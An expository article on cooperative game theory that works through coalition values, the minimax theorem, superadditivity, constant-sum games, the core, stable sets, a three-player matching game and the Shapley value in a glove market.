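# Coalition Values, the Shapley Value and Zero-Sum Games

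## Players, coalitions and the value of a coalition

Cooperative game theory is the mathematical study of what groups of people, firms or states can gain by acting together, and how they might divide the gain. It took its modern shape in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The theory assumes that participants can make binding agreements, enforced from outside the game. *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) gives the example of two parties in a parliament that sign a pact on how they will vote. Non-cooperative game theory treats each participant as acting alone and admits only agreements that every party would keep out of self-interest. A coalition is any subset of the players who can make a binding agreement, and the grand coalition, written N, contains all the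 players. Cooperative theory describes each coalition by one number, the total that its members can secure, and leaves out almost everything else about the conflict.

### Strategies, mixed and correlated

Coalition values usually come from a strategic game, which consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every situation the player might face. Two chess players could in principle each choose a strategy before the game, and those two strategies would determine every move.

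Suppose that two people must each go to the park or to the café, without seeing what the other does. The payoffs, player 1's first, come from a game that Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, use as their standing example of cooperation:

| | Player 2: park | Player 2: café |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: park** | 2, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Player 1: café** | −1, −1 | 1, 2 |

A player may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. The payoff is then an average over the possible outcomes. If each player tosses their own coin, they meet only half the time, and each averages 0.25. If they toss a single coin together, and both go to the park on heads and to the café on tails, they always meet and each averages 1.5. Such a joint random choice is called a correlated strategy.

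Neither player would gain by breaking that arrangement once the coin has landed. But suppose they agree to go to the park for certain, and player 1, who would receive 2, promises to give player 2 0.5 afterwards. After receiving the 2, player 1 has no selfish reason to pay, so player 2 can rely on the promise only if it is binding.

The side payment also depends on transferable utility, the assumption that payoffs can pass between players like money, so that one player receives in full what another gives up. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everyone in their economy pursues money and that money is identical with satisfaction. Luce and Raiffa require only that players can pay each other in money and that each player's utility for money is roughly linear over the sums at stake. A dollar need not mean as much to one player as to another. When utility is transferable, a coalition can be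 described by its total payoff, and how its members split that total is a separate problem. For the pair above, the total is 3 at either the park or the café.

### What a player can guarantee

Player 1's worth alone is harder to determine because it depends on what player 2 does. One cautious approach is to assume that player 2 only wants to keep player 1's payoff as low as possible. The situation then becomes a zero-sum game, in which the payoffs always add up to zero. Player 1 gets 2 if both go to the park, 1 if both go to the café, and −1 if they go to different places. Player 2's payoff is the negative of player 1's.

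Without randomising, player 1 can be sure only of −1, while player 2, by going to the café, can be sure only of holding player 1 to 1. Mixed strategies close the gap. Let player 1 go to the park with probability p. The average winnings are

- 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 if player 2 goes to the park,
- −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p if player 2 goes to the café.

Player 1 wants to make the smaller of the two expected payoffs as large as possible. This happens when they are equal, at p = 2/5, where both are 1/5. If player 2 goes to the park with probability 2/5, player 1 gets 1/5 on average wherever player 1 goes. So player 1 can guarantee an average of 1/5, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from averaging more.

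John von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlour games"), proved that the two sides always meet in this way. For every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies there is a number V, the value of the game, such that one player has a mixed strategy that averages at least V against any opponent, and the other has a mixed strategy that never concedes more than V on average. If M is the table of the first player's winnings, and x and y are the two players' lists of probabilities, then

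max over x of min over y of xMy = min over y of max over x of xMy = V.

This is the minimax theorem. The French mathematician Émile Borel had seen the importance of mixed strategies earlier, but Forgó recounts that Borel tried to prove the equality, failed, and came to doubt that it held in general.

### From strategies to coalition values

The minimax theorem concerns two players, but most conflicts have more. Von Neumann reduced these to two-player games by supposing that everyone outside a coalition S, the complement N∖S, unites against it. Each side then acts as a single player and may use correlated strategies. If the original game is zero-sum, so is this one, and the minimax theorem gives it a single value, v(S). If it is not zero-sum, v(S) is the maximin value, the largest total that S can guarantee itself whatever the outsiders do. Assuming a united opposition is deliberately pessimistic.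 As Luce and Raiffa point out, the outsiders can do together anything they could do in several separate groups, so S can face nothing worse.

The characteristic function v assigns each coalition its value. A game with n players has 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one, so v consists of 2ⁿ numbers. Three players give 8 numbers and ten give 1,024. The value of the empty coalition is always 0. For the park and the café, the full list is v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1/5, v({2}) = 1/5 and v({1, 2}) = 3.

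The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Cooperative game* traces cooperative games back to the 1928 paper, and von Neumann and Morgenstern report that one of them developed the theory in stages, in 1928 and again in 1940 and 1941. Replacing strategies with coalition values was attractive because it extended a theory that worked for two players to any number. It also makes the description of a game much shorter. By Forgó's count, the game tree of chess has 421 positions once each side has moved, and nobody could write out a complete list of strategies for the game. Serrano's *Cooperative Games* (2007) gives another reason people still use the approach: non-cooperative predictions can shift with small details, such as who moves when, and the coalition approach looks for conclusions that do not depend on them.

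### When merging pays

A characteristic function is superadditive if two separate coalitions never lose by merging:

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common.

Every list of maximin values is superadditive. S can secure v(S) whatever the other players do, including those in T, and T can likewise secure v(T). If S and T merge, their members can keep playing as before, so together they secure at least v(S) + v(T), and coordination may bring more. Luce and Raiffa also report the converse, that any superadditive list with v(∅) = 0 is the characteristic function of some strategic game.

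*Introduction and Definition of TU games*, a lecture on games with transferable utility, gives an example with three players. Each player alone is worth 0. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 90, players 1 and 3 80, players 2 and 3 70, and the grand coalition is worth 105.

This game is superadditive, because adding the third player to any pair raises the total. If the grand coalition were worth only 85, the game would not be superadditive, because players 1 and 2 earn 90 without player 3. A maximin calculation could not produce values that violate superadditivity, but an economist who assigns coalition values directly may well choose such values, for example when large groups are expensive to run or two members dislike each other.

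A game is essential if some coalition gains by forming, and inessential otherwise. In an inessential game with players worth 10, 20 and 30 alone, the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50 and all three together are worth 60, so there is nothing to bargain over. A superadditive game is essential exactly when v(N) exceeds the sum of what the players are worth alone. The lecture's game is essential because v(N) is 105 and that sum is 0.

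Even when cooperation pays, the players must still decide how to divide the proceeds. Suppose the three players divide the 105 equally, 35 each. Player 3 can offer player 1 a separate deal that gives each of them 40. Player 2 can outbid that with a deal at 45 each. Player 3 can then offer player 1 46 and keep 34, and so on. The core is the set of divisions of v(N) that give every coalition at least its own coalition value, so that no coalition can do better by making a separate deal. Serrano traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who described such "final settlements" in 1881, and credits Donald Gillies with bringing it into game theory in the 1950s.

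Here the core is empty. The three pairs would need 90, 80 and 70, a total of 240. Each player belongs to two pairs, so the three players together would need 120, but they have only 105. A superadditive game can therefore have an empty core. If the grand coalition were worth exactly 120, the core would contain a single division, with 50 for player 1, 40 for player 2 and 30 for player 3. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, compares the two conditions when single players are worth 0, every pair is worth a and all three players together are worth b. For positive a, superadditivity requires only that b be at least a, while a non-empty core requires b to be at least 3a/2.

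### When one side's gain is the other's loss

A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, and zero-sum if that number is 0. In a constant-sum game a coalition that raises its own total lowers the outsiders' total by the same amount, and the minimax theorem then leaves no slack between them. The characteristic function satisfies

v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N) for every coalition S,

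and a characteristic function with this property is itself called constant-sum. The implication does not run backwards. Imagine a two-player game that pays nothing to anybody, except for one outcome in which each player loses 1 and which either of them can avoid. Every coalition value is 0, so the characteristic function is constant-sum, yet the payoffs add up to 0 in some outcomes and to −2 in another.

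The simplest constant-sum example with three players is majority voting over a prize of 1. Any two players win it, so each pair and the grand coalition are worth 1, and a single player is worth 0. The core is empty here too, and Luce and Raiffa show that the same is true of every essential constant-sum game, so whatever division the players settle on, some coalition could do better by leaving. If a division were in the core, any coalition S would receive at least v(S) and the outsiders at least v(N∖S). In a constant-sum game those two values add up to v(N), so each side would receive exactly its value. Each player would then receive exactly what they are worth alone, and the value of any coalition would be the sum of its members' values alone, which would make the game inessential.

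### What the numbers leave out

The list of coalition values omits much of the strategic game, including the order of moves, the information players have when they move, and what a player loses by carrying out a threat. The last omission can be serious. Luce and Raiffa illustrate this with an example from the mathematician J. C. C. McKinsey. Player 1 has no choice to make. Player 2 chooses between an outcome where player 1 gets nothing and player 2 loses 1,000, and an outcome where player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets nothing. We would expect player 1 to get the 10. But player 2 *can* hold player 1 to 0, so v({1}) = 0, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 10, and these values don't distinguish the two players.

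Changing the unit of payment, or giving each player a fixed sum before play starts, should not alter anybody's strategy, so Luce and Raiffa count two characteristic functions as equivalent if such changes turn one into the other. Under this definition there is only one essential two-player game, in which each player is worth 0 alone and the two are worth 1 together. The park and the café and McKinsey's lopsided game are therefore equivalent. There is also only one essential constant-sum game for three players, which is majority voting.

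The assumption of a united and hostile opposition is also hard to defend outside zero-sum games, where outsiders can hurt S without helping themselves. In a passage that Ray quotes, von Neumann and Morgenstern grant that the outsiders' desire to harm a coalition is "by no means obvious". They suggest that outsiders may at least extract a payment by threatening harm, and then rest their case on "success in examples". Luce and Raiffa were not persuaded, and thought the players in such theories "conservative in the extreme". They said they had limited faith that the theory as it stood could explain how coalitions form, though they urged social scientists to keep working with it.

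A reader can usefully ask how a game's coalition values were derived (including what players outside a coalition are assumed to do), whether the values are superadditive, whether they are constant-sum, and what each player receives. The core is often empty or contains many divisions, so the last question needs a rule that always selects exactly one. The best-known such rule is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average value they add to the players who arrived before them, over all orders of arrival.

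## A three-player matching game in which the odd one pays

In majority voting, the rules fix the coalition values, since any two players win the prize. In most conflicts, the values must be calculated from what the players can do, and a small parlour game shows the whole calculation. Burger and Freund describe it in their 1963 textbook, *Introduction to the Theory of Games*, and Iqbal and Toor (2018) restate it in *Quantum Cooperative Games* as the starting point for a quantum version. Three players, A, B and C, each pick 1 or 2 without seeing the others' picks. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise, the odd one pays 1 to each of the other two.

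| Who is odd | Picks of A, B, C | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 1, 1 or 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1, 2, 2 or 2, 1, 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 1 or 2, 1, 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 2 or 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The payoffs in every row add up to 0, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because every player has the same options and the numbers 1 and 2 are interchangeable.

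Suppose the players have no agreements and each tosses their own coin. All three match a quarter of the time, and each player is the odd one a quarter of the time. A therefore loses 2 with probability 1/4, wins 1 with probability 1/2, and averages 0. No player can do better alone, because heads and tails both average 0 against two people tossing separate coins.

### Two against one

If B and C form a coalition, they act as one player with four joint plans against A, who has two. The entries below are the combined winnings of B and C, which equal A's losses.

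| | A picks 1 | A picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **B picks 1, C picks 1** | 0 | 2 |
| **B picks 1, C picks 2** | −1 | −1 |
| **B picks 2, C picks 1** | −1 | −1 |
| **B picks 2, C picks 2** | 2 | 0 |

When B and C pick different numbers, one of them is bound to be the odd one. That player pays 1 to the partner, which stays inside the coalition, and 1 to A, which does not. So both mismatched plans cost the pair 1 whatever A does. Picking 1 together is better against either choice of A's, and so is picking 2 together. Game theorists call a plan dominated when another plan does better against everything the opponent can do, and a sensible player never uses one. Without the two dominated rows, this remains:

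| | A picks 1 | A picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pick 1** | 0 | 2 |
| **Both pick 2** | 2 | 0 |

Let the pair pick 1 together with probability l. Its average winnings are 2(1 − l) if A picks 1 and 2l if A picks 2. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at l = 1/2, where both are 1. A can do the matching calculation from the other side. If A picks 1 with probability m, the pair averages 2(1 − m) by picking 1 together and 2m by picking 2 together, and A does best to set m = 1/2, which holds the pair to 1. The value of the two-coalition game is therefore 1 for the pair and −1 for A. By symmetry the same holds for every other pair, and the grand coalition is worth 0 because all the payoffs add up to 0 whatever happens. The full characteristic function is

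- v(∅) = 0,
- v({A}) = v({B}) = v({C}) = −1,
- v({A, B}) = v({A, C}) = v({B, C}) = 1,
- v({A, B, C}) = 0.

### One coin between two players

The pair's value of 1 depends on B and C tossing a single coin and keeping the result from A. If A learned the result, A would pick the same number and nobody would pay.

If B and C each toss their own coin instead, they mismatch half the time, and their combined winnings average 0. No cleverer pair of separate mixed strategies does better. Let B pick 2 with probability q and C pick 2 with probability r. From the payoff formula that Iqbal and Toor give for mixed strategies, the pair's average total is

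- 4qr − (q + r) if A picks 1,
- 4qr − 3(q + r) + 2 if A picks 2.

Let s = q + r, which lies between 0 and 2. Since qr is at most s²/4, the two totals are at most s(s − 1) and (s − 1)(s − 2). The first bound is at most 0 when s ≤ 1, and the second is at most 0 when s ≥ 1, so for any q and r, A has a pick that keeps the pair's total at 0 or less. Two players who cannot coordinate their random choices can guarantee a total of 0 and no more, which is why the definition of a coalition value allows correlated strategies.

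B and C do not need a binding contract to follow the coin toss. Suppose the toss calls for both to pick 2 while A chooses at random. B averages 1/2 by picking 2. If B secretly switches to 1, then half the time A has also picked 1 and B wins 1, and half the time A has picked 2 and B loses 2, so B averages −1/2. The contract still matters because B and C may want to divide their winnings unequally, and each may want to stop the other from leaving for a better offer before the toss.

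### Why merging never lowers a maximin value

B and C are worth −1 each alone and 1 together, so joining raises their combined value by 3. A single player's value of −1 is calculated by assuming that the other two have united. If all three players would otherwise toss separate coins, B and C already average 0 each, so joining gains them only 1 in total. Of the gain of 3, then, 2 arises because B and C no longer have to treat each other as opponents, and 1 comes from sharing a coin.

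The gain could not have been negative, because two coalitions that merge can always keep playing as they did apart. The full proof also has to settle how the merged coalition makes its random choices. Write u_S(x, z) for the average total that the members of a coalition S receive when S plays the correlated strategy x and the outsiders play the correlated strategy z. The maximin value is

v(S) = max over x of min over z of u_S(x, z).

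Take two coalitions S and T with no member in common. Let x\* be a strategy that guarantees S at least v(S), and y\* one that guarantees T at least v(T). Now let S and T merge, and let the merged coalition do something quite unimaginative: the members of S play x\*, the members of T play y\*, and the two groups make their random choices independently. Whatever the remaining players do, say z, everyone outside S is then playing one particular joint strategy, namely y\* combined with z. Since x\* yields at least v(S) against every joint strategy of the outsiders, it yields at least v(S) against this one. By the same reasoning the members of T receive at least v(T). The merged coalition therefore has a strategy that guarantees v(S) + v(T), and its best strategy guarantees at least as much:

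v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The two groups must randomise independently, because S's guarantee assumes that its opponents' choices do not depend on its coin. The proof does not use the sum of the players' payoffs, so it covers every strategic game with finitely many strategies, zero-sum or not. In the matching game, x\* and y\* are two separate coin tosses. They guarantee B and C an expected total of 0, which is more than the −2 that the proof requires, and sharing one coin raises the total to 1.

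### Why the two sides' values add up to the total

In the matching game, each pair's value and the third player's value add up to 0, which is v(N). In every constant-sum strategic game, the values of a coalition and its complement likewise add up to v(N), and proving this requires the minimax theorem.

Suppose the payoffs always add up to c. Then v(N) = c, and whatever S does not receive goes to the outsiders, so u_{N∖S} = c − u_S. The outsiders' maximin value is

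v(N∖S) = max over z of min over x of [c − u_S(x, z)]

= c − min over z of max over x of u_S(x, z)

= c − max over x of min over z of u_S(x, z)

= c − v(S).

The second line moves the constant outside and flips the signs, since maximizing c minus a quantity means minimizing that quantity. The third line swaps "max" and "min". Von Neumann's theorem permits this because the two-coalition game has two players, each able to mix a finite list of joint plans. Rearranging the last line gives v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N).

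Without mixed strategies, the identity fails even in the matching game. If B and C had to commit to a fixed plan, they could guarantee at most 0, because A might match them. If A had to commit to a fixed number, A could guarantee only −2. These values sum to −2 rather than 0. Superadditivity alone would allow this gap, since it requires only that v(S) + v(N∖S) not exceed v(N).

### A constant-sum list from a game that is not constant-sum

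A game can satisfy the identity even if its payoffs don't have a constant sum, as the earlier two-player game with one avoidable loss showed. This can happen even when neither player can affect the other's payoff. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1 and receive the number they chose. Then v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 2, so the characteristic function is constant-sum, but the payoffs add up to 0, 1 or 2 depending on the choices.

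Both of those games are inessential, so their players have nothing to bargain over, but the converse can fail in essential games too. Suppose each player in the matching game can also burn one unit of their own money. Burning never helps the coalition that does it and never hurts anyone else, so all eight coalition values stay the same. The game is still essential and its characteristic function is still constant-sum, but the payoffs now add up to anything from 0 down to −3.

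A weaker form of the converse does hold. The players' total can never exceed v(N), because the grand coalition could choose any outcome itself. Suppose the characteristic function is constant-sum and the outsiders play a strategy that guarantees them v(N∖S). Then S gets at most v(N) − v(N∖S) = v(S), so the outsiders hold S to its maximin value just by protecting their own payoff. Maximin's assumption that the outsiders unite against S is therefore harmless in such games, even when the payoffs do not have a constant sum. The assumption becomes doubtful when v(S) + v(N∖S) is less than v(N), as it is for the pair choosing between the park and the café, where each player is worth 1/5 alone and the two are worth 3 together.

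### The excluded player can always outbid

Any two players have good reason to join forces. In any division of v(N), the three payoffs add up to 0. The three pairs' totals count each player twice, so they also add up to 0, and at least one pair gets 0 or less. That pair could secure 1 by itself, so every division leaves some pair at least 1 short. The core is therefore empty, as in every essential constant-sum game.

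Suppose that B and C have agreed to match and take 1/2 each, which leaves A paying 1. A can propose to match with B instead, giving B 0.6 and keeping 0.4. C now faces a loss of 1 and can offer A an equal split, which A prefers to 0.4. That agreement leaves B paying 1, and B can then make a new offer. The excluded player can always make a better offer to one of the partners, because they have only 1 to share and at least one of them gets no more than 1/2. The excluded player can promise that partner slightly more than 1/2, keep slightly less than 1/2, and still be almost 1.5 better off than when paying 1.

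If signed agreements are binding, the bidding stops when two players sign. The coalition values alone don't determine which pair that will be, because they don't include who meets whom first or how long offers stay open.

### Every essential three-player constant-sum game is majority voting

The matching game looks unlike a vote, and a majority in a vote wins a prize of 1 while two matching players win 1 from an unwilling third. For bargaining purposes the games are the same, since a change of unit and some fixed payments turn one into the other. In symbols, v and v′ are strategically equivalent if there is a positive number k, and a payment aᵢ for each player i, such that for every coalition S

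v′(S) = k·v(S) + the sum of aᵢ over the members of S.

The matching game has the same coalition values as three-player majority voting once its stakes are measured in a unit three times as large, so that k = 1/3, and each player receives 1/3 before play begins. A single player is then worth −1/3 + 1/3 = 0, a pair is worth 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and the grand coalition is worth 0 + 1 = 1.

The same conversion applies to divisions. If player i receives xᵢ in the old game, they receive k·xᵢ + aᵢ in the new one. The amount by which a coalition's value exceeds what the division gives it is then k times as large as before, because the fixed payments cancel. Since k is positive, a coalition that would gain by leaving in one game would also gain by leaving in the other. The division in which B and C get 1/2 each and A pays 1 becomes one in which B and C still get 1/2 each and A gets 0. The division in which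 nobody pays becomes one in which each player gets 1/3.

Every essential constant-sum game with three players reduces to majority voting in this way. Let players 1, 2 and 3 be worth a, b and c alone, and let the grand coalition be worth w. By the constant-sum identity, players 1 and 2 together must be worth w − c, players 1 and 3 must be worth w − b, and players 2 and 3 must be worth w − a. Subtracting from each coalition's value what its members are worth alone leaves 0 for each single player and d = w − a − b − c for each pair and for the grand coalition. Since the game is essential, d is positive, and dividing by it gives 0 for single players and 1 for every larger coalition.

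For example, suppose the players are worth 10, 20 and 30 alone and 100 together. The pairs are then worth 70, 80 and 90. Player 3 starts with the most, 30, but once each player has set aside what they can get alone, 40 remains, and any two players can secure all of it. The three players are therefore in identical positions when dividing the surplus.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had a different strategic version of the game. Each player names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they receive 1/2 each and the third pays 1. If no two players name each other, nobody gets anything. A pair can win by agreeing to name each other, without using a coin. The eight coalition values are the same as in the matching game, even before any rescaling, so they don't reflect the differences between the two games, including the secrecy on which B and C depended.

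With four players, the reduction no longer leads to a single game. After the same subtraction and division, single players are worth 0 and trios are worth 1, but the values of pairs can vary. The value of players 1 and 2 determines that of players 3 and 4, because the two must add up to 1. Four players can be split into pairs in three ways, so three numbers between 0 and 1 remain free, and each choice of them gives a different game.

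### What a stable set allows

Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that every division of the majority game was open to some objection, so they looked for stable sets of divisions. They considered only divisions of v(N) that give each player at least what that player is worth alone. One such division x dominates another, y, if there is a coalition S whose members all get more in x than in y, and whose total share in x is no more than v(S), so that S can enforce it. This differs from dominance between rows of a payoff table. A set of divisions is stable if no division in the set dominates another in the set, and each division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

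In the majority game, one stable set consists of the three divisions in which two players split the prize equally and the third gets nothing. Between any two of these, one player gains, one loses and one gets the same. The player who gains is worth 0 alone and cannot enforce the change, so none of the three dominates another. If two players each get 1/2, the third gets 0 and the division is one of the three, so in any other division at least two players get less than 1/2. Those two prefer the division in the set that gives each of them 1/2, and together they can enforce it.

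In terms of the matching game, this stable set predicts that two players will combine and win 1/2 each while the third pays 1, but not which two. It also suggests why a player might refuse a better offer from the excluded player. If A is excluded and offers B 0.6, keeping 0.4, the resulting division is outside the stable set, and the division that gives A and C 1/2 each dominates it. If B accepts, C can win A over with an equal split, leaving B to pay 1, so a cautious B may refuse the extra 0.1. This argument works only if the players already regard the equal split as normal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted each stable set in this spirit, as a standard of behaviour that a society might accept.

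For any fixed amount t with 0 ≤ t < 1/2, another stable set consists of all divisions that give one particular player exactly t and split the remaining 1 − t between the other two in any way. Suppose player 3 gets the fixed amount. A move from one division in the set to another benefits only one of players 1 and 2, so again nobody can enforce it. In a division outside the set, if player 3 gets more than t, then players 1 and 2 together get less than 1 − t, and some division in the set is better for both. If player 3 gets less than t, then one of the other two, say player 1, gets at most 1/2. Since 1 − t is more than 1/2, players 1 and 3 both prefer the division in the set that gives player 1 all of 1 − t and player 3 the amount t, and they can enforce it.

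Von Neumann and Morgenstern called such sets discriminatory, and showed that the game's only other stable set is the set of three equal splits. In the matching game's units, the player singled out may receive any fixed amount that is at least −1 and less than 1/2.

Having so many stable sets badly weakens the prediction, because every division of the prize in the majority game, including the equal split of 1/3 each, belongs to at least one of them. In any division, a player with the smallest share gets at most 1/3, so the division belongs to the discriminatory stable set that fixes this player's payoff at that share. The theory restricts which divisions can be acceptable *together*, but an observer who does not already know the players' standard of behaviour cannot use it to rule out any single outcome.

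Some larger games, by contrast, have no stable set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called a stable set a "solution", and the natural conjecture was that every game has at least one. Lucas (1968), in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution*, disproved this with a ten-player game. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* shows that there are games with 14 or more players that have neither a stable set nor any division in the core.

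A rule that always selects exactly one division, and treats players in identical positions identically, must give each player 0 in the matching game, because the three payoffs must be equal and add up to 0. The Shapley value is also 0 for each player. The first player to arrive adds −1, the second raises the total from −1 to 1 and so adds 2, and the third lowers it from 1 to 0 and so adds −1. Each player is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, so each averages (−1 + 2 − 1)/3 = 0. The players also average 0 each if they toss separate coins without any agreement.

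## One left glove and two right gloves: how the Shapley value divides a gain

In the matching game, symmetry alone settled what each player should get. A market with a scarce good is a harder test. Suppose that player 1 owns a left glove and players 2 and 3 own one right glove each. A pair sells for 1, and a single glove is worthless. Lloyd Shapley, the American mathematician who devised the Shapley value, studied such markets with any number of owners on each side. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, credits a coalition with every pair it can assemble:

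v(S) = the number of left gloves in S or the number of right gloves in S, whichever is smaller.

If v(12) stands for the value of the coalition of players 1 and 2, and so on, the list is

- v(1) = v(2) = v(3) = 0,
- v(12) = v(13) = 1 and v(23) = 0,
- v(123) = 1.

A coalition's value in this game does not depend on what outsiders do. Players 1 and 2, for example, can sell their pair for 1 whatever player 3 does with the spare glove. Shapley warns that coalition values are too pessimistic when the worst threats are costly to carry out, as in McKinsey's game, but the glove game involves no threats.

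The game is superadditive, since two coalitions that merge can still make every pair they could make separately. It is not constant-sum, because v(1) + v(23) = 0 while v(123) = 1. Neither player 1 nor the coalition of players 2 and 3 can gain anything without the other's cooperation.

### Six orders of arrival

Three players can arrive in six orders. In each order one player completes a pair of gloves and adds 1, and the other two add 0. A player's Shapley value is therefore the share of orders in which that player completes the pair.

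| Player who completes the pair | Orders of arrival | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 2-1-3, 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 3-2-1 | 4/6 = 2/3 |
| Player 2 | 1-2-3 | 1/6 |
| Player 3 | 1-3-2 | 1/6 |

Player 1 adds value unless they arrive first, when nobody has yet brought a right glove. Player 2 adds value only by arriving after player 1 and before player 3.

With n players there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, so nobody wants to write them all out. The general formula groups the orders by the coalition S that player i finds on arrival. If S has s members, then

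φᵢ(v) = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The weight in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The s members of S can line up in s! ways, and the players after i can line up in (n − s − 1)! ways. We get the same weights if we draw a size s uniformly from 0 to n − 1 and then draw a coalition of that size at random from the other players. Player 1 therefore meets 0, 1 or 2 right gloves with probability 1/3 each and adds 0, 1 or 1 respectively, for an average of 2/3.

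Shapley uses the same shortcut for a game with n − 1 peasants and a landlord whose cornfield they can work. If k peasants harvest a crop worth f(k), the landlord's share is the average of f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1), and the peasants split the rest equally. The glove game has the same form, with the owner of the left glove as a landlord who needs only one peasant.

The Shapley value doesn't require players to arrive in any actual order. In his 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games* (put online by Cambridge University Press in 2009), Shapley aimed to value the prospect of having to play a game, so that a game could be one of the outcomes in a larger decision. Whether a player would accept that value instead of playing depends on their attitude to risk. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, proved that the Shapley value equals the utility of playing exactly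 for players who are neutral to two kinds of risk. Ordinary risk is the risk in a lottery, and strategic risk comes from not knowing how a bargain with other players will end. If k players can earn 1 only by all agreeing, a player neutral to strategic risk values a place among them at 1/k. A risk-averse owner of a right glove might sell their place in the game for less than its Shapley value of 1/6.

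### Four axioms

Shapley derived the formula from axioms, conditions that an acceptable rule for dividing v(N) ought to meet in every game. In Serrano's version there are four:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players receive the same payoff if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
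- Additivity: let v + w be the game that credits each coalition S with v(S) + w(S). Each player's payoff in v + w is then their payoff in v plus their payoff in w.

Shapley listed only three, because one of his axioms covered both efficiency and null players.

Most criticism concerns additivity, but efficiency has also been criticized. Serrano points out that the name fits only superadditive games, because in other games the players may earn more by staying in separate coalitions. Luce and Raiffa accepted the axiom for an arbitrator, who should distribute the whole gain. They thought it "an n-fold combination of wishful thinking" as a description of what players expect from a game, since bargaining can break down.

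### Why only one rule satisfies the axioms

Shapley proved that exactly one rule meets all four conditions. The proof breaks a game into simple pieces called unanimity games. For a non-empty coalition T, the unanimity game e_T assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and 0 to every other coalition. Players outside T therefore add nothing to any coalition, and a coalition needs every member of T to earn anything.

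In such a game with stakes c instead of 1, a player outside T adds nothing to any coalition and so receives 0 by the null-player axiom. Any two members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they all receive the same amount. By efficiency the payoffs add up to c, so each member of T must receive c divided by the number of players in T.

Every game is a sum of such pieces. Define the dividend h(T) of a coalition as the part of v(T) that smaller coalitions inside T do not already account for:

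h(T) = v(T) − the sum of h(R) over all non-empty coalitions R strictly inside T.

The name "dividend" goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. We calculate dividends upwards from single players, whose dividends are v(1), v(2) and so on. By construction, the dividends of all the coalitions inside S add up to v(S). The game h(T) × e_T contributes h(T) to exactly those coalitions S that contain T, so v is the sum of the games h(T) × e_T over all T.

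Additivity now lets us add up the payoffs piece by piece. Player i must receive

φᵢ(v) = the sum, over all coalitions T that contain i, of h(T) / (number of players in T).

At most one rule can therefore satisfy the axioms, and the average over arrival orders does. In any order the players' contributions add up to v(N), because each one starts from the total the previous player reached. If two players are interchangeable, swapping their places in every order swaps their contributions, so their averages are equal. A null player adds 0 in every order. In every order, a player's contribution in v + w is the sum of its contributions in v and w.

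The dividends of the glove market and of the matching game, with its players renumbered 1, 2 and 3, are as follows.

| Coalition | Glove market | Matching game |
|---|---|---|
| Each single player | 0 | −1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All three | −1 | −6 |

The glove market is thus e₁₂ + e₁₃ − e₁₂₃. Player 1 could make a pair with player 2 or with player 3, and each pair is worth 1, split equally between its two members. But there is only one left glove, so counting both pairs overstates the total by 1, and all three players share the correction equally. Player 1 receives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each of the others receives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

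In the matching game, each player starts with −1, gets half of the 3 from each of two pairs, and takes a third of the −6, for a total of −1 + 3/2 + 3/2 − 2 = 0.

The game −e₁₂₃, in which three players lose by coming together, is not superadditive, so it cannot arise as a list of maximin values. The proof can avoid such games by moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation. Here, the glove market plus e₁₂₃ equals e₁₂ + e₁₃. All these games are superadditive, and additivity gives the same Shapley value.

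### The core leaves the right gloves nothing

The core of the glove market contains only one division, in which player 1 receives the whole 1. Players 1 and 2 can earn 1 by themselves, so together they must receive at least 1, which leaves nothing for player 3. The same argument with players 1 and 3 leaves nothing for player 2. Under the Shapley value, players 1 and 2 together receive 5/6, so they could gain 1/6 by leaving player 3 out.

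The argument for the core is based on competition. Suppose player 1 is about to buy player 2's glove for 1/6. Player 3's glove is otherwise worthless, so player 3 will sell it for 1/10, and player 1 would have to turn down this better offer to end up paying 1/6. Player 2 can then undercut player 3, and the price keeps falling until it reaches 0, which is also the price economists predict in a competitive market for a good in oversupply.

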